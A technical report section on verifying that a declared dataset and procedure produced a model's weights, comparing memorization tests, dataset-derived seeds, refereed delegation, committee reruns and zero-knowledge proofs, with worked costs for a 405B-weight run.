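Rerunning a segment of training requires the optimizer state, suitable chips and a cluster that both the developer and the auditor trust. Running text through the saved checkpoints and measuring the loss is much easier, and can answer some of the same questions. Choi and colleagues developed such tests for a problem they call proof-of-training-data, in which the developer must convince the auditor that a declared dataset, and no other, produced the final weights. The researchers assume that a dishonest developer can use any feasible amount of compute to forge this proof.

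The tests need only the weights, so an auditor of the 405B run would read 810 GB per checkpoint instead of up to 5.7 TB. The auditor's chips can also differ from the developer's, because rounding differences barely change an average loss.

### Measuring recent memorization

For a while after training on a text, a language model predicts it slightly better than comparable text it has never seen. To measure this advantage, the auditor needs held-out texts, which come from the same dataset but which the developer kept out of training. The memorization score of a text d at checkpoint W is

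M(d, W) = (average loss of W on held-out texts) − (loss of W on d)

and its jump over segment i is

Δ(d, i) = M(d, W_i) − M(d, W_{i−1})

Suppose the average held-out loss falls from 3.02 to 3.00 during a segment because the model is improving in general. The loss on one of the segment's own texts falls from 3.05 to 2.95, so its score rises from −0.03 to 0.05, a jump of 0.08. The loss on a text from outside the segment falls from 3.06 to 3.04, so its score stays at −0.04 and its jump is zero. Both scores start below zero because the texts are harder than average, but this extra difficulty cancels out in the jump.

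The auditor can use the jumps to check the declared data order. They first find the median jump over segment i for texts from the whole run. If the model didn't train on the declared texts in that segment, each declared text has about a 50% chance of exceeding the median. If 70 out of 100 exceed it, the probability of getting at least that many by chance is about 0.00004. If the effect is weaker and only 52% exceed the median, the auditor needs about 10,000 declared texts to be equally confident.

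A similar comparison limits how much of the declared data the developer could have left out. The auditor finds the value below which a tenth of the held-out texts' jumps fall. Few texts that the model really trained on should fall below it, while any that the developer skipped should behave like held-out texts. If F is the fraction of texts below the cutoff and r is the share of the segment that the developer skipped, then

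F_declared = (1 − r) × F_trained + r × F_held-out ≥ r × F_held-out

and therefore

r ≤ λ = F_declared / F_held-out

Suppose 1% of the texts the model trained on fall below the cutoff. If the developer skipped nothing, λ is 1% / 10% = 10%, so at most a tenth of the data is missing. If the developer skipped half, F_declared is 5.5% and λ is 55%. λ is only an upper limit, so a high value doesn't prove that data is missing. The auditor has to rerun the segment to find out.

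### Deriving the seed from the dataset

These tests would be worth little if the developer could find a second dataset that fitted the same checkpoints equally well. Known forgeries of this kind depend on the forger choosing convenient starting weights, or choosing or ordering the data to steer the training. Choi and colleagues take away both choices by computing the run's random seed from the data itself:

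s = H(H(d_1) ∘ H(d_2) ∘ … ∘ H(d_a) ∘ s_rand)

Here H is a hash function, d_1 to d_a are the texts, and ∘ joins strings end to end. The developer picks s_rand, a 32-bit number, so it can train on the same data more than once with different seeds. Public random generators turn the seed s into the starting weights and the order of the texts. The last texts in that order become the held-out set.

Suppose a developer trained on a forbidden document and later declares a harmless one in its place. The new document has a different hash, which changes the seed, the starting weights and the position of every text, so the recorded starting weights no longer match. With 1,000 segments, only about one text in 1,000 would fall into the segment where the model was trained on it, so the order test would fail almost everywhere. The developer can't work backwards from a desired order to a dataset that produces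 it, and can only guess and check.

The auditor can recompute the seed from the hashes without seeing the texts. At the speed given earlier, one H100 could hash all 62 TB of the 405B model's training text in only about 13 minutes, if the disks could supply the data that fast.

The scheme also assumes that training from a new starting point won't lead back to the old final weights. Choi and colleagues support this with an informal argument from symmetry. The b hidden units in a layer can be reordered in b! ways without changing what the network computes, which gives about 3.6 million arrangements for ten units. Random starting weights are equally likely to lead to any of these arrangements, so training should be extremely unlikely to end near a particular set of final weights. The argument assumes that the arrangements are far apart, and it fails for simple linear models, which end up with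 nearly the same weights wherever they start.

There is some experimental support for larger networks. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (2025) describes two models with 7 billion weights, trained on the same dataset from different starting weights and in a different order. Statistical tests found no relationship between their weights at any checkpoint up to 18 billion tokens. This rules out accidental convergence, at least early in training, but is little evidence about what a determined forger could do. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) warns that an auditor may never know whether a transcript is the only feasible one that leads to the weights.

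The dataset has to be complete before training begins. If it arrives in stages, the developer can compute a new seed for each stage, provided that each stage has too many possible orders to try them all. Like hashing the data in advance, the defense doesn't work for online or reinforcement learning. It also fails for methods that train several models together.

Honest runs can also depart from their planned order. *LLM360* (2023) documents the training of Amber, an open model with 7 billion weights. The loss stopped being a valid number on four of the 360 chunks of data, so the team skipped those and finished by training on the first four chunks again. An audit would need rules for declaring such changes, or the order test would flag honest runs as false.

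### What the tests caught

Choi and colleagues trained GPT-2, with 124 million weights, for 18,000 steps on 8.8 billion tokens and saved a checkpoint every 1,000 steps. They also tested published checkpoints from Pythia, a family of open models with a known data order, using the models with 70 million, 410 million and 1 billion weights.

On average, each segment's texts had their highest memorization score at the checkpoint immediately after that segment. The pattern was visible in a sample of 1% of the data, and sometimes in 0.1%. It was clearer in larger models, and it weakened towards the end of training, when the learning rate is low. In the smallest Pythia model, it had almost disappeared by the last 18 checkpoints, but in the largest it was still clear.

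To test for omitted data, they left out 5%, 50% or 95% of the data in a GPT-2 segment. The limit λ reliably distinguished these segments from complete ones, even when only 5% of the data was missing. λ was also tight for honest segments of the two larger Pythia models, but not for the smallest. For the largest model, λ was still about 5% with checkpoints 5,000 steps apart, so the omission test may not need closely spaced checkpoints.

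Researchers also spliced two GPT-2 runs together after the ninth checkpoint. The weights changed abruptly at the splice, and later checkpoints showed no memorization of the data listed before the splice. A record with invented checkpoints was harder to spot by plotting the average held-out loss over the run and looking for sudden changes, because the forged curve matched the expected one. The memorization scores still revealed the forgery because they didn't peak at the matching checkpoints. The same happened with invented checkpoints for the largest Pythia model.

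The table combines these experiments with the gaps that the paper acknowledges:

| False report | Memorization tests | Size of weight changes |
|---|---|---|
| Declared data left out | Flagged | Not reported |
| Two runs spliced together | Flagged | Flagged |
| Invented checkpoints | Flagged | Can miss them |
| Substantial extra data in a few segments | Missed | Flagged |
| Extra data in every segment | Missed | Missed |
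| A little extra data in a few segments | Missed | Missed |

Memorization tests can't find undeclared extra data because the auditor doesn't have the texts to test. But a large addition to one segment makes the weights move further than in neighboring segments, as in the GPT-2 experiments described earlier. With the smallest Pythia model, adding about 3% more text from the same source to a segment in the middle of training was enough to cause a visible spike in this movement. If the developer adds data to every segment, no segment stands out, but rerunning a few randomly chosen segments should expose the additions.

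The tests therefore can't yet detect a single copyrighted book or a small set of texts that plants a backdoor. They also miss small changes made directly to the weights, and Choi and colleagues suspect that misreported training settings could hide larger changes.

### What the tests cost

The full set of tests measures losses on four samples per segment, each equal to 1% of the segment's data. Computing a loss takes about a third as much compute as training on the same text, so the total is 4 × 1% × 1/3, or about 1.3% of the training compute. For a $100 million run, that is $1.3 million, which already exceeds an audit budget of 1%.

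But a sample's reliability depends mostly on its size, not on the share of the data it covers. In the GPT-2 experiments, 1% of a segment was about 4.9 million tokens. If samples of that size were also enough for the 405B model, testing 1,000 segments would cost about $40,000. The developer would still have to store the weights from every checkpoint and give the auditor access to them.

### Larger models

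Amber, a model with 7 billion weights, provides some evidence of the effect. *LLM360* took 1,000 sequences from each chunk of training data, gave the model the first 32 tokens and counted how many of the next 32 it reproduced. Each checkpoint reproduced the latest chunk much better than earlier ones. *LLM360* didn't save the optimizer state, so an auditor couldn't rerun Amber's training exactly but could still apply the loss tests.

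The advantage on recent text may be short-lived. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) inserted whole batches of new text into the training of a model with 1.5 billion weights and tracked its loss on them. The loss reached its lowest point about 25 steps after the model trained on a batch, then gradually returned to the level of a model that had never trained on it. With checkpoints 1,000 steps apart, the tests may therefore be less sensitive to text from the start of a segment than to text from the end.

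The speed of forgetting probably depends on model size and batch size, according to *Train Once, Answer All*. Late batches of the 405B run were about 33 times as large as those in the GPT-2 experiments. It's hard to say whether the effect would be stronger in the 405B run, as the trend with model size suggests, or weaker because each text would leave less of a trace in such a large batch.

### Testing a finished model against its claimed data order

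By the end of training, a text's position in the data order makes little difference to how well the model predicts it. *Exploring Forgetting in Large Language Model Pre-Training* (2024) found that GPT-2 XL predicted early and late training data about equally well. *Emergent and Predictable Memorization in Large Language Models* (2023) cites a finding that a passage's position in training doesn't affect whether a Pythia model memorizes it word for word.

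A finished model retains a small trace of the order of its training data, which becomes detectable with enough texts. In *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference*, Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues (2025) measured the likelihood a finished model assigned to each training text and correlated this with the order in which the model was trained on them. They wanted to help developers prove that someone else was using their model, but an auditor could use the same test to check a developer's claimed data order.

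The correlations were typically between 0.001 and 0.1. For a correlation ρ over n texts, the test statistic is about ρ√n, so a correlation of 0.01 over a million texts gives 10, and the probability of a result that high by chance is about 10⁻²³. This calculation is valid only if the developer shuffled the data at random, which the dataset-derived seed would guarantee. Some texts are easier to predict than others, and correcting for this by subtracting an unrelated model's likelihoods cut the number of texts needed by about a factor of ten.

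Kuditipudi and colleagues tested models from the Pythia and OLMo families, with 1 to 12 billion weights. One Pythia model, with 2.8 billion weights, had apparently been trained on a dataset that still contained duplicates, although its documentation says they had been removed. The probability of getting this result by chance was about 10⁻⁶⁰. Researchers had commonly used this model to study training, so the error had gone unnoticed despite much ordinary scrutiny.

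The trace also survived further training. In one OLMo model with 7 billion weights, the order of the first pass through the data was still detectable after training on another 2.3 trillion tokens. The test also usually worked on fine-tuned versions and on models that returned only text instead of probabilities. A developer could therefore let an auditor check a finished model without sharing any checkpoints. To protect its data, the developer could disclose the order of only some documents, such as those from Wikipedia.

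A pass shows that the claimed data order had a detectable effect on the model, but not that the developer used all of the declared data or only that data. A developer who trained on the declared data and then added more would still pass. A related method uses a model's internal activations to infer the order in which it learned things. *Fresh in memory* (2025) demonstrated this for fine-tuning and left open whether it works for pre-training data.

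The largest model in these experiments has 12 billion weights, about one thirty-fourth as many as Llama 3.1 405B. Nobody appears to have published a test of the memorization effect at frontier scale. A developer could easily run one on its own checkpoints, since measuring a 405B model's losses on 5 million tokens costs about $10 in computing per checkpoint.

### Choosing what to rerun

Later researchers have criticized these tests for proving too little. Liu and Sharma (2026) compared the tests directly with their own scheme in *Training Witnesses* and found that the tests couldn't reliably detect added data. Su, Yao and colleagues (2026) object in *OVIG* that evidence of which data a model has seen doesn't establish that the developer followed the declared training process. Choi and colleagues had themselves called their tests heuristic and an opening proposal.

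In their full protocol, the auditor first checks the starting weights and rejects the record if they don't match the seed. The auditor then tests every segment for its data order, omitted data, held-out loss and weight change. Suspicious segments are usually rerun before the auditor reaches a verdict, along with some chosen at random. SciCheck, by Nguyen and colleagues, likewise uses a statistical judge to screen every run before any reruns.

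Whether the memorization tests are a good use of the auditor's compute depends on the type of false report. The tests use 1.3% of compute, which is enough to rerun 13 more segments out of 1,000. If only one segment is invented, those extra reruns have a 1.3% chance of including it, while the tests examine every segment and will probably flag it. The tests don't help against hidden additions, so the 13 reruns are clearly better there. Training on forbidden data and underreporting compute are both additions, and they are the violations regulators are most likely to care about.

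The memorization tests make undeclared data harder to hide. A developer who leaves out declared data to make room for it, so that the weights still move by a normal amount, risks failing the omission test. The tests are therefore worth running if they cost closer to $40,000 than $1.3 million, as long as the auditor doesn't cut the random sample to pay for them.

Liu and Sharma offer a formal guarantee instead, but their method takes more resources. Their software records a compact fingerprint of the weights and a hash of the data at every training step, and recomputes randomly chosen steps during training. If it checks 1% of steps, the chance of missing all 300 altered steps is 0.99^300, or about 5%. In their experiments, the software caught added, omitted and substituted data at close to the theoretical rates.

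Liu and Sharma measured the added training time on models with up to 2 billion weights. Training the largest, split between two GPUs, took up to 19% longer, far more than a 1% audit budget would allow. The practical version also depends on an obfuscated program that runs on the developer's own machines, and they assume that the developer can't forge its behavior or alter its code. That may be reasonable for a public leaderboard of research models, the use they built it for, but it is a lot to assume about a state that fully controls the hardware.

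## Making the developer or a rival do the recomputation

Rerunning part of a frontier training run takes a cluster that few auditors own. The developer and some of its rivals have such clusters. Either could do most of the computing, provided the auditor can check the work with little compute.

### Asking the developer for closer checkpoints

Choi and colleagues suggest having the developer retrain a chosen segment on its own cluster and save checkpoints closer together. The auditor then picks one of the shorter segments between these checkpoints, and the two repeat the process until the remaining segment is short enough for the auditor to check. This is meant for cases where the developer's hardware is too specialized or expensive for an auditor to buy.

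Suppose the auditor starts with a 1,000-step segment and divides by ten each time. The developer reruns the segment and hands over a state every 100 steps. The auditor picks one 100-step piece, and the developer reruns it with a state every ten steps. After one more round, the auditor has a single step to rerun. The developer has rerun 1,000 + 100 + 10 = 1,110 steps. At the 405B run's price of roughly $100 per step, that costs the developer about $110,000 and the auditor about $100. On 128 GPUs as efficient as Meta's, one step takes about 13 minutes, while the whole segment would take nine days. Dividing by two would also work, but it takes ten rounds and makes the developer rerun nearly 2,000 steps.

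Shavit suggested something similar in a footnote. The auditor would ask for extra states between two checkpoints, each with a lower loss than the one before, and the developer would recompute them in its own data center. To keep these states confidential, a neutral cluster would still have to check them, but it would not need to be equipped for large-scale training. Falling loss is weak evidence by itself, though, since Choi and colleagues fabricated checkpoints with a convincing loss curve.

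Neither paper works out the idea in detail, and nobody appears to have since built or analyzed a version for a single developer. In the recent systems by Xia and colleagues and Nguyen and colleagues, the auditor still does the reruns.

A serious weakness is that the developer recomputes the states after learning which segment the auditor has chosen. Suppose the real run used forbidden data throughout that segment. The developer can train on the declared data for 999 steps and then jump to the recorded end state in one false step. If the auditor picks pieces at random, each round has a one-in-ten chance of keeping the false step, so the auditor reruns that step only one time in 1,000. Rerunning the whole segment would always expose the mismatch.

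The auditor might notice the jump. A jump covering a tenth of the distance that the weights moved over the segment is about three times as long as a normal step if normal steps point in random directions, and 100 times as long if they all point the same way. But looking for unusual movement is an unreliable way to find altered steps. Xia and colleagues ranked the steps of fine-tuning runs on a 7-billion-weight model by changes in loss and the size of the updates. The most suspicious group contained 9 of the 15 steps with an altered learning rate, but only 1 of the 15 skipped updates.

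If the developer has to publish a hash of the full state at every step during training, it can no longer choose where the mismatch falls. The auditor can then pick single steps at random and check them without going through several rounds. If 5% of steps are false, checking 59 gives a 95% chance of finding at least one. For each check, the developer reruns an average of 500 steps from the nearest saved checkpoint, which costs about $3 million in all. The auditor reruns only the 59 steps, for about $6,000. The method requires deterministic training. If only one step in 1,000 is false, the auditor needs about 3,000 checks, and repeating the entire run would be cheaper for the developer.

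### Finding one false step with a second run

Someone who has honestly repeated the training can locate a single false step without any sampling. Canetti, Riva and Rothblum published a method for doing this in 2013, called refereed delegation. Two parties run the same program, and if their results differ, a referee with very little computing power determines who is wrong. Since both parties start from the same state, there must be a step where they agree on the state before it but not on the state after it. At least one of them computed that step incorrectly, and the referee only has to redo it.

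The referee can find the first step where the two parties' states differ by repeatedly halving the range to search. In a run of a million steps, both parties send the hash of their state at step 500,000. If the hashes match, the referee searches the second half, and otherwise the first. Ten rounds reduce the search to about 1,000 steps, and 20 rounds reduce it to one, because 2^20 is 1,048,576. Srivastava and colleagues use this kind of search on a Merkle tree of checkpoints. A trainer who refuses to reveal a hash in time fails the audit.

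Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues (2025), in *Verde*, adapted refereed delegation to neural networks. They replace halving with fewer, larger rounds, because sending up to 100 hashes at once is easy. The parties save N checkpoints during training, rerun the first stretch on which they disagree, save N more within it, and so on. Each party therefore repeats this fraction of the run:

1/N + 1/N² + 1/N³ + … = 1/(N − 1)

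With N = 20, a dispute over a million steps takes five rounds, and each party reruns 5.3% of the training. With N = 100, it takes three rounds, and each party reruns 1%. For the 405B model, 100 full states take up 567 TB, and rerunning 1% of the training would cost each party about $1 million.

Arun and colleagues avoid hashing every step because hashing an 8-billion-weight model took about 15 seconds on their Apple M3 processor. A large cluster can hash its state in milliseconds, as calculated earlier. Each party could then send the referee a million hashes, totaling 32 MB, and the referee would find the disputed step immediately.

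Even one step of a large model is a lot of work for a small referee, so Verde continues the search inside the step. The parties list every operation in order, such as a matrix multiplication, with hashes of the numbers going in and coming out. The referee finds the first entry where the lists differ. What happens next depends on the difference:

- If the parties disagree about which operation comes next, the referee looks it up in the agreed program.
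- If they disagree about an input, the referee traces it to the starting checkpoint or to an earlier operation whose output both sides accepted.
- If they disagree only about the output, the referee recomputes that operation.

Arun and colleagues estimate that a single operation takes about a hundredth of the resources needed to run the model. The parties can also split the operation into smaller parts. To settle a dispute over a single sum of 16,384 products in the 405B model, the referee would need only about 66 KB of inputs.

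### The cost of matching bits

These methods all fail if two honest parties can get different bits from the same computation. Arun and colleagues therefore wrote RepOps, a library that makes different GPUs add numbers in the same order. In a matrix multiplication with RepOps, the GPU can compute the entries of the result in parallel, but it has to add up the products for each entry one after another.

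They compared it with standard software:

| Task | GPU | Extra time |
|---|---|---|
| Training DistilBERT (66 million weights) | T4 | 258% |
| Training DistilBERT | A100, 40 GB | 312% |
| Training a Llama model with 1 billion weights | T4 | 374% |
| Training the same Llama model | A100, 40 GB | 67% |
| LoRA fine-tuning of a Llama model with 8 billion weights | A100, 80 GB | 126% |

The paper gives inconsistent figures for the overhead on matrix multiplication alone. Its introduction puts the overhead below 30% for large matrices, but its detailed results show about 35% on one GPU and 60% to 70% on another.

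RepOps works on only one GPU at a time and only in 32-bit arithmetic. The comparison ran the standard software in 32-bit arithmetic too, so the slowdown would be greater against the faster 16-bit training that large runs use. If the 67% slowdown applied to a $100 million run, two runs would cost about $334 million. Two parties with the same type of GPU could instead use ordinary deterministic kernels, which have a measured slowdown of 1.6% to 8.2%. Both runs together would then cost between $203 million and $216 million.

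A different approach is to search for a disagreement too large for rounding to explain. *TAO* (2025) describes such a search for neural networks run on different kinds of chip, with a separate tolerance for each operation. The last check uses either a mathematical limit on rounding error or a committee vote. This approach avoids RepOps' slowdown but again requires deciding how much difference to allow.

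Even on identical chips, an unreported hardware fault that changes a weight makes two honest runs differ from that point on. The referee would correctly find a wrong operation but blame an innocent party. To look for more serious problems, the second party would then have to continue from the developer's recorded state, probably by restarting from the developer's checkpoint at the beginning of every segment.

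### Who could be the second party?

Verde guarantees the right result if at least one party is honest. If all parties are dishonest, the referee accepts a false result, and if they all submit the same false result, no dispute arises. Arun and colleagues say the method needs a broad supply of trainers who are unlikely to collude or to share a data center.

That is hard to arrange when the developer is a state, or a company acting on its orders. The state could instruct every domestic company with a large enough cluster to confirm the same false result. A foreign rival has a strong incentive to look for violations, and it doesn't have to be trustworthy, since if it made a false accusation, the referee would find the operation that the rival got wrong. But the rival needs the developer's code, settings and training data to repeat the run, and repeating it correctly gives the rival an exact copy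 of the model. Few governments would agree to that for a model with military uses.

The second run could be done on a neutral cluster, but that cluster would have to be about as large as the developer's, which is the expense this approach was meant to avoid. If the developer owns the only suitable cluster, nobody else can do the second run in a reasonable time. The rival could rerun only a random sample of segments, which would bring the cost back down to about $5.9 million for 59 segments. But the rival would still see the weights, and the check would miss a single false step outside the sample.

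The referee, too, learns about the training run. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey, points out that Verde's referee has to hold the whole program and be able to carry out a matrix multiplication. In the version that Arun and colleagues describe, the referee also has access to the training data. A second run, like any other rerun, can't expose a program that copies in precomputed weights.

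### Accepting a result unless someone objects

If most training runs are honest, a second run is usually wasted. Optimistic verification accepts a result by default and repeats the computation only after a challenge. Srivastava and colleagues propose that a client who becomes suspicious of a model hire an auditor to repeat the training. If the auditor gets a different result, the search identifies the disputed stretch, and a judge with little computing power can rerun it. In their example, the judge might rerun one epoch. For a language model trained on most of its text only once, one epoch would be nearly the entire run, so the search would have to continue down to a single step.

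Somebody needs grounds to make a challenge. A client may notice that a model performs badly, but a regulator won't usually notice hidden training data by using the model. Su and colleagues therefore combine acceptance by default with random checks in OVIG, their system for outsourced fine-tuning. The provider pays a deposit, trains the model, saves its state at regular intervals and commits to those states. A committee then reruns a random sample of the intervals and votes. If the majority rejects any of them, the provider loses its payment and some or all of its deposit.

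The new part is how the committee judges a rerun. It takes the recorded end weights and its own, computes the gradient at each on the same batch of data, and compares the two gradients entry by entry. For a small shift δ in the weights, the gradients differ by about

g(W + δ) − g(W) ≈ Hδ

where H describes how sharply the loss curves in each direction. Take two shifts of equal length, one in a direction with curvature 100 and the other in a direction with curvature 0.01. A test of weight distance treats them the same, but the first changes the gradient 10,000 times as much.

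Su and colleagues set the limits by repeating a short stretch of honest training on different GPUs and recording how far the gradients differ. They set a separate limit at each of a range of percentiles, so that averaging doesn't hide large differences in a few entries. They triple these limits when applying them. The committee's GPUs can therefore differ from the provider's, and nobody has to train deterministically.

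They tested this on a language model with 4 billion weights (Qwen3-4B), the text classifier BERT-large, an image classifier and an image generator. The provider skipped a tenth of a batch, reused old gradients, secretly used lower precision or altered the inputs. The gradient test caught every false interval and rejected no honest ones. Those rates apply only to intervals that the committee reruns. In the paper's cost example, the committee reruns 25 of the 500 intervals in a million-step run, which gives it about a 73% chance of finding a false interval if 5% are false.

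False alarms could be more common in other settings. When Su and colleagues set the limits with one dataset and applied them to another, the test rejected up to 1.1% of honest intervals. At that rate, an honest provider would have a 24% chance of failing an audit of 25 intervals.

They also simulated a provider who knows the limits and adds as much manipulation as those limits allow, aiming to change the model's answers to 100 chosen examples. On Qwen3-4B, the attack changed 86% of the answers with no check, 86% under the memorization test, and none under the gradient test. A limit on weight distance stopped the attack when the interval was one step, but let it change 31% of the answers with intervals of 400 steps and all of them with intervals of 2,000. This is strong evidence against relying on weight distance over long intervals.

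The result is weaker evidence against memorization tests than it appears. Su and colleagues applied a simplified version to stretches of ten steps, without the reruns in Choi and colleagues' full protocol. Choi and colleagues had also already acknowledged that their protocol could miss small changes to the weights.

OVIG could miss a change that barely affects the gradient on the test batch. Su and colleagues claim to detect only deviations that are visible in the gradient, and they leave out attacks on the optimizer state. Most of their experiments trained only a small part of each model. For the cost measurements, they trained a block of 25 million weights in Qwen3-4B, using a simple optimizer that has no running averages to save.

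Verification added 14.3% to the computing with five committee members, intervals of 2,000 steps and a 5% sample. A 1% sample added only 3.1%, but it raised the provider deposit needed to make cheating unprofitable from $493 to $2,436. A deposit is unlikely to deter a state that badly wants the model.

### Comparing the costs and what each side reveals

The table applies the methods to a $100 million run training 405 billion weights over a million steps. It uses OVIG's 14.3%, but nobody has tested whether that figure holds at this size.

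| Method | Extra computing | Auditor's share | Storage | Who sees the model and data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Auditor reruns 59 segments | $5.9 million | All of it | 5.7 PB | Auditor or neutral cluster, for the sample |
| Developer narrows down 59 segments | $6.5 million | About $6,000 | 5.7 PB | Auditor or neutral cluster, for the pieces checked |
| Rival repeats the run | At least $100 million | One operation | 0.57 PB per party | Rival sees everything |
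| Committee checks a 5% sample | $14.3 million | All of it | 2.8 PB | Every committee member, for the sample |

These methods provide different levels of assurance. An honest rival finds even a single false step, while the developer's own recomputation is weak evidence unless hashes from the original run commit the developer to every intermediate state. OVIG requires no less computing and exposes no fewer secrets than having a single auditor rerun the same sample. Its advantage is tolerating different chips while leaving less room for manipulation.

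For an agreement between states, it looks most practical for the developer to do the recomputation, with a hash for every step. A neutral cluster of 128 GPUs could hold the full state of the 405B model and rerun 59 single steps in about 13 hours, and the rival would never receive the weights. But the cluster would have to combine results in exactly the same order as the developer's 16,384 GPUs did, which nobody has publicly demonstrated for a model of this size.

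## Zero-knowledge proofs of training

Nearly every check described so far requires the developer to hand its weights or training data to someone else, even if only to a neutral cluster. With a zero-knowledge proof, the developer would keep both. It would do the computation on its own machines and produce a proof, a file the auditor can check without repeating the computation.

### What a proof would give an auditor

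The developer proves a precise claim, such as "running this procedure on the data behind this hash turns the first checkpoint into the second". The developer can produce a proof that passes the auditor's check if the claim is true, but has only a negligible chance of doing so if it is false. The auditor learns nothing about the weights or the data except that the claim is true. A rival state could therefore check a training run without receiving the model.

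The proof covers only the claim as its programmers wrote it. If they forget a condition, a developer may be able to prove something false without anyone noticing. A proof that training used the committed data doesn't reveal what that data contains. To show that the contents meet a limit, the developer would have to prove a further claim. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues suggest proving that a public classifier flags less than an agreed fraction of a random sample of the data.

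### Why proving costs so much

The developer first has to translate the computation into constraints, which are equations in a finite field (whole-number arithmetic that keeps only the remainder after division by a fixed prime). In the simplest approach, every multiplication becomes at least one constraint. For functions such as exponentials, the developer instead proves that each input-output pair appears in a public table.

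*Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026), a review with its own measurements, reports that GPUs are poorly suited to generating these proofs. A GPU's fastest circuits handle numbers of 8 or 16 bits, while proofs use numbers of 31 to 256 bits. A proof also has to account for every intermediate value, in addition to the weights. To prove one LoRA fine-tuning step of a model with 7 billion weights, the software allocates about 2.9 TB of GPU memory in total. The job fits on one 80 GB GPU only because the software handles one layer at a time.

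Matrix multiplication makes up most of the work, and a protocol called sumcheck greatly reduces the computation needed to prove it. In sumcheck, the developer claims that a polynomial g, summed over all 2^n ways of setting its n variables to 0 or 1, equals c.

1. The developer sends g_1(X), the same sum with the first variable left open.
2. The auditor checks that g_1(0) + g_1(1) = c and picks a random number v_1. The developer now has to prove that the sum over the remaining variables equals g_1(v_1).
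3. They repeat this for every variable. Only a single value of g is then left, which the auditor checks against the developer's commitment.

A developer whose total is wrong has to send a wrong polynomial, and two different polynomials of degree μ agree at no more than μ points. The chance that a wrong total passes all n rounds is therefore at most μn divided by the size of the field. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) uses sums of up to 2^23 terms (about 8 million) and polynomials of degree 4 in a field of about 2^255 elements, which puts the chance below 2^−248. The auditor needs only 23 short rounds, but the developer still has to work through all the terms.

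Sumcheck relies on exact arithmetic, but GPUs round their results. Most systems therefore prove a fixed-point version of the model, which replaces the original values with whole numbers on a chosen scale. The proof then covers a slightly different computation from the one the GPU performed. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues accept this difference for checking a model's answers but not for training, where the auditor wants to know that a particular series of GPU operations produced the recorded weights.

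Rounding also rules out Freivalds' algorithm, a simpler test. To check that C = AB, the auditor picks a random vector r and compares A(Br) with Cr. For matrices with 16,384 rows and columns, this takes about 800 million multiplications instead of 4.4 trillion. But rounding usually makes the two results differ slightly even when the developer computed C correctly, so the test would reject honest work. The test would work if developers trained with 8-bit integers and summed their products exactly, but Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues know of no frontier model whose whole pre-training uses that format.

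### Costs reported so far

Xia and colleagues and Liang and colleagues collect costs from the papers that introduced each system:

| What the developer proves | System | Weights in the model | Proving time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output for a 2,048-token prompt | zkLLM | 13 billion | 803 seconds |
| One LoRA fine-tuning step | VeriLoRA | 13 billion | 249 seconds |
| One full training step | Kaizen | 10.1 million | 882 seconds |
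| One full training step | ZKAudit | 3.5 million | 328 seconds |
| Loss on 512 tokens | zkLLMPoT | 13 billion | 131 seconds (sum of separate parts) |

The hardware, number formats and input lengths differ, so only large gaps between these figures mean much.

Proofs of full training steps exist only for small networks. Kaizen proves training steps for an image classifier with about 1/40,000 as many weights as Llama 3.1 405B. Each step takes 882 seconds to prove, so proving a million steps would take 28 years.

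VeriLoRA can handle a much larger model because LoRA leaves the original weights unchanged. Proving a fine-tuning step takes about 1,000 times as long as running it, so proving a 1,000-step run would take almost three days on one GPU. The review by Xia and colleagues, one of whom also worked on VeriLoRA, includes a new measurement of the 13-billion-weight model. Proving a step with 2,048 tokens took 327 seconds and required more than 40 GB of GPU memory. Checking VeriLoRA's proofs took 14% to 31% as long as producing them, so checking can also take the auditor a long time.

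In a blog post that has not been peer-reviewed, a vendor claims to prove 53 output tokens per second for a model with 31 billion weights on a single H100, using 8-bit integers. This is the fastest speed in the review. If the claim is true, developers willing to use such formats may soon be able to prove inference with fairly little compute. The result doesn't directly help with proving training in BF16.

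Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues cite an overhead of about 500,000 times for proving a complete frontier run, a figure they take from Baker and colleagues' 2025 RAND paper. The figure is an estimate, since nobody has proved a run anywhere near that size. Proving all of a $100 million run at that overhead would cost $50 trillion.

### Committing to everything and proving a sample

The design that Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues published in June 2026 avoids the expense of proving a whole training run by committing to all of it and proving only small, randomly chosen parts.

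1. Before training, the developer publishes a hash that fixes three things: a private specification of one training step, the dataset and the starting weights W_0. In symbols, it is H(H(specification) ∥ root(dataset) ∥ root(W_0)), where ∥ joins strings and "root" is the root of a Merkle tree. The auditor then picks random texts from the dataset, and the developer proves one complete training step on them. This ties the specification to a program that the developer's GPUs can really run.
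2. During training, the GPUs compute Merkle roots for six tables of intermediate values in every layer at every step. The developer publishes these roots in a chain. A device on the network separately hashes the traffic between machines, which makes it harder to invent roots for training that never happened.
3. When the chain is complete, the auditor opens a secret seed that it committed to before training. The seed determines which steps, layers and table entries the developer must prove.
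4. The developer recovers the weights for a chosen step, from a rolling window or by replaying from a checkpoint, and reruns the step on its own GPUs to get the intermediate values back.
5. The developer feeds the sampled values into a zero-knowledge virtual machine, software that can prove it ran a given program correctly. The program is public, and checks the values against the published roots.

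Suppose the auditor samples the entry in row r and column j of a matrix product. The developer gives the program row r of the first matrix and column j of the second. The program uses Merkle paths to check that both belong to the committed matrices. It then multiplies and adds the numbers in the same order as the GPU, with the same rounding, and checks that the result matches the committed entry. The auditor receives a proof of about 200 KB and never sees the numbers or the specification.

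The GPUs do the rerun outside the virtual machine, so the developer has to prove only the sampled entries. Unlike the fixed-point systems, the program reproduces BF16 arithmetic by splitting each number into its sign, exponent and mantissa and applying the rounding rules. This takes an estimated 90 constraints for each multiplication and addition.

The program accepts only standard training operations from a fixed list. This should make it hard to include "training" code that overwrites the weights with precomputed values, a forgery that an ordinary rerun can't detect.

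### What one proof costs

As with segments, if a fraction f of the entries is wrong, a random sample of k misses them all with probability (1 − f)^k. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues want this to be at most 10^−20 when 1% of the entries are wrong. For small f,

k ≈ ln(10^20) / f = 46.05 / 0.01 = 4,605

The exact formula gives 4,583. The same sample has a 99% chance of finding an error if 0.1% of the entries are wrong, but only a 37% chance if 0.01% are wrong. In one of the 405B model's largest weight matrices, 0.01% is about 87,000 weights. The protection is also weaker for attention, where each entry takes more work to check and the design samples only 500. If 1% of the attention entries are wrong, that sample has a 0.7% chance of missing the error.

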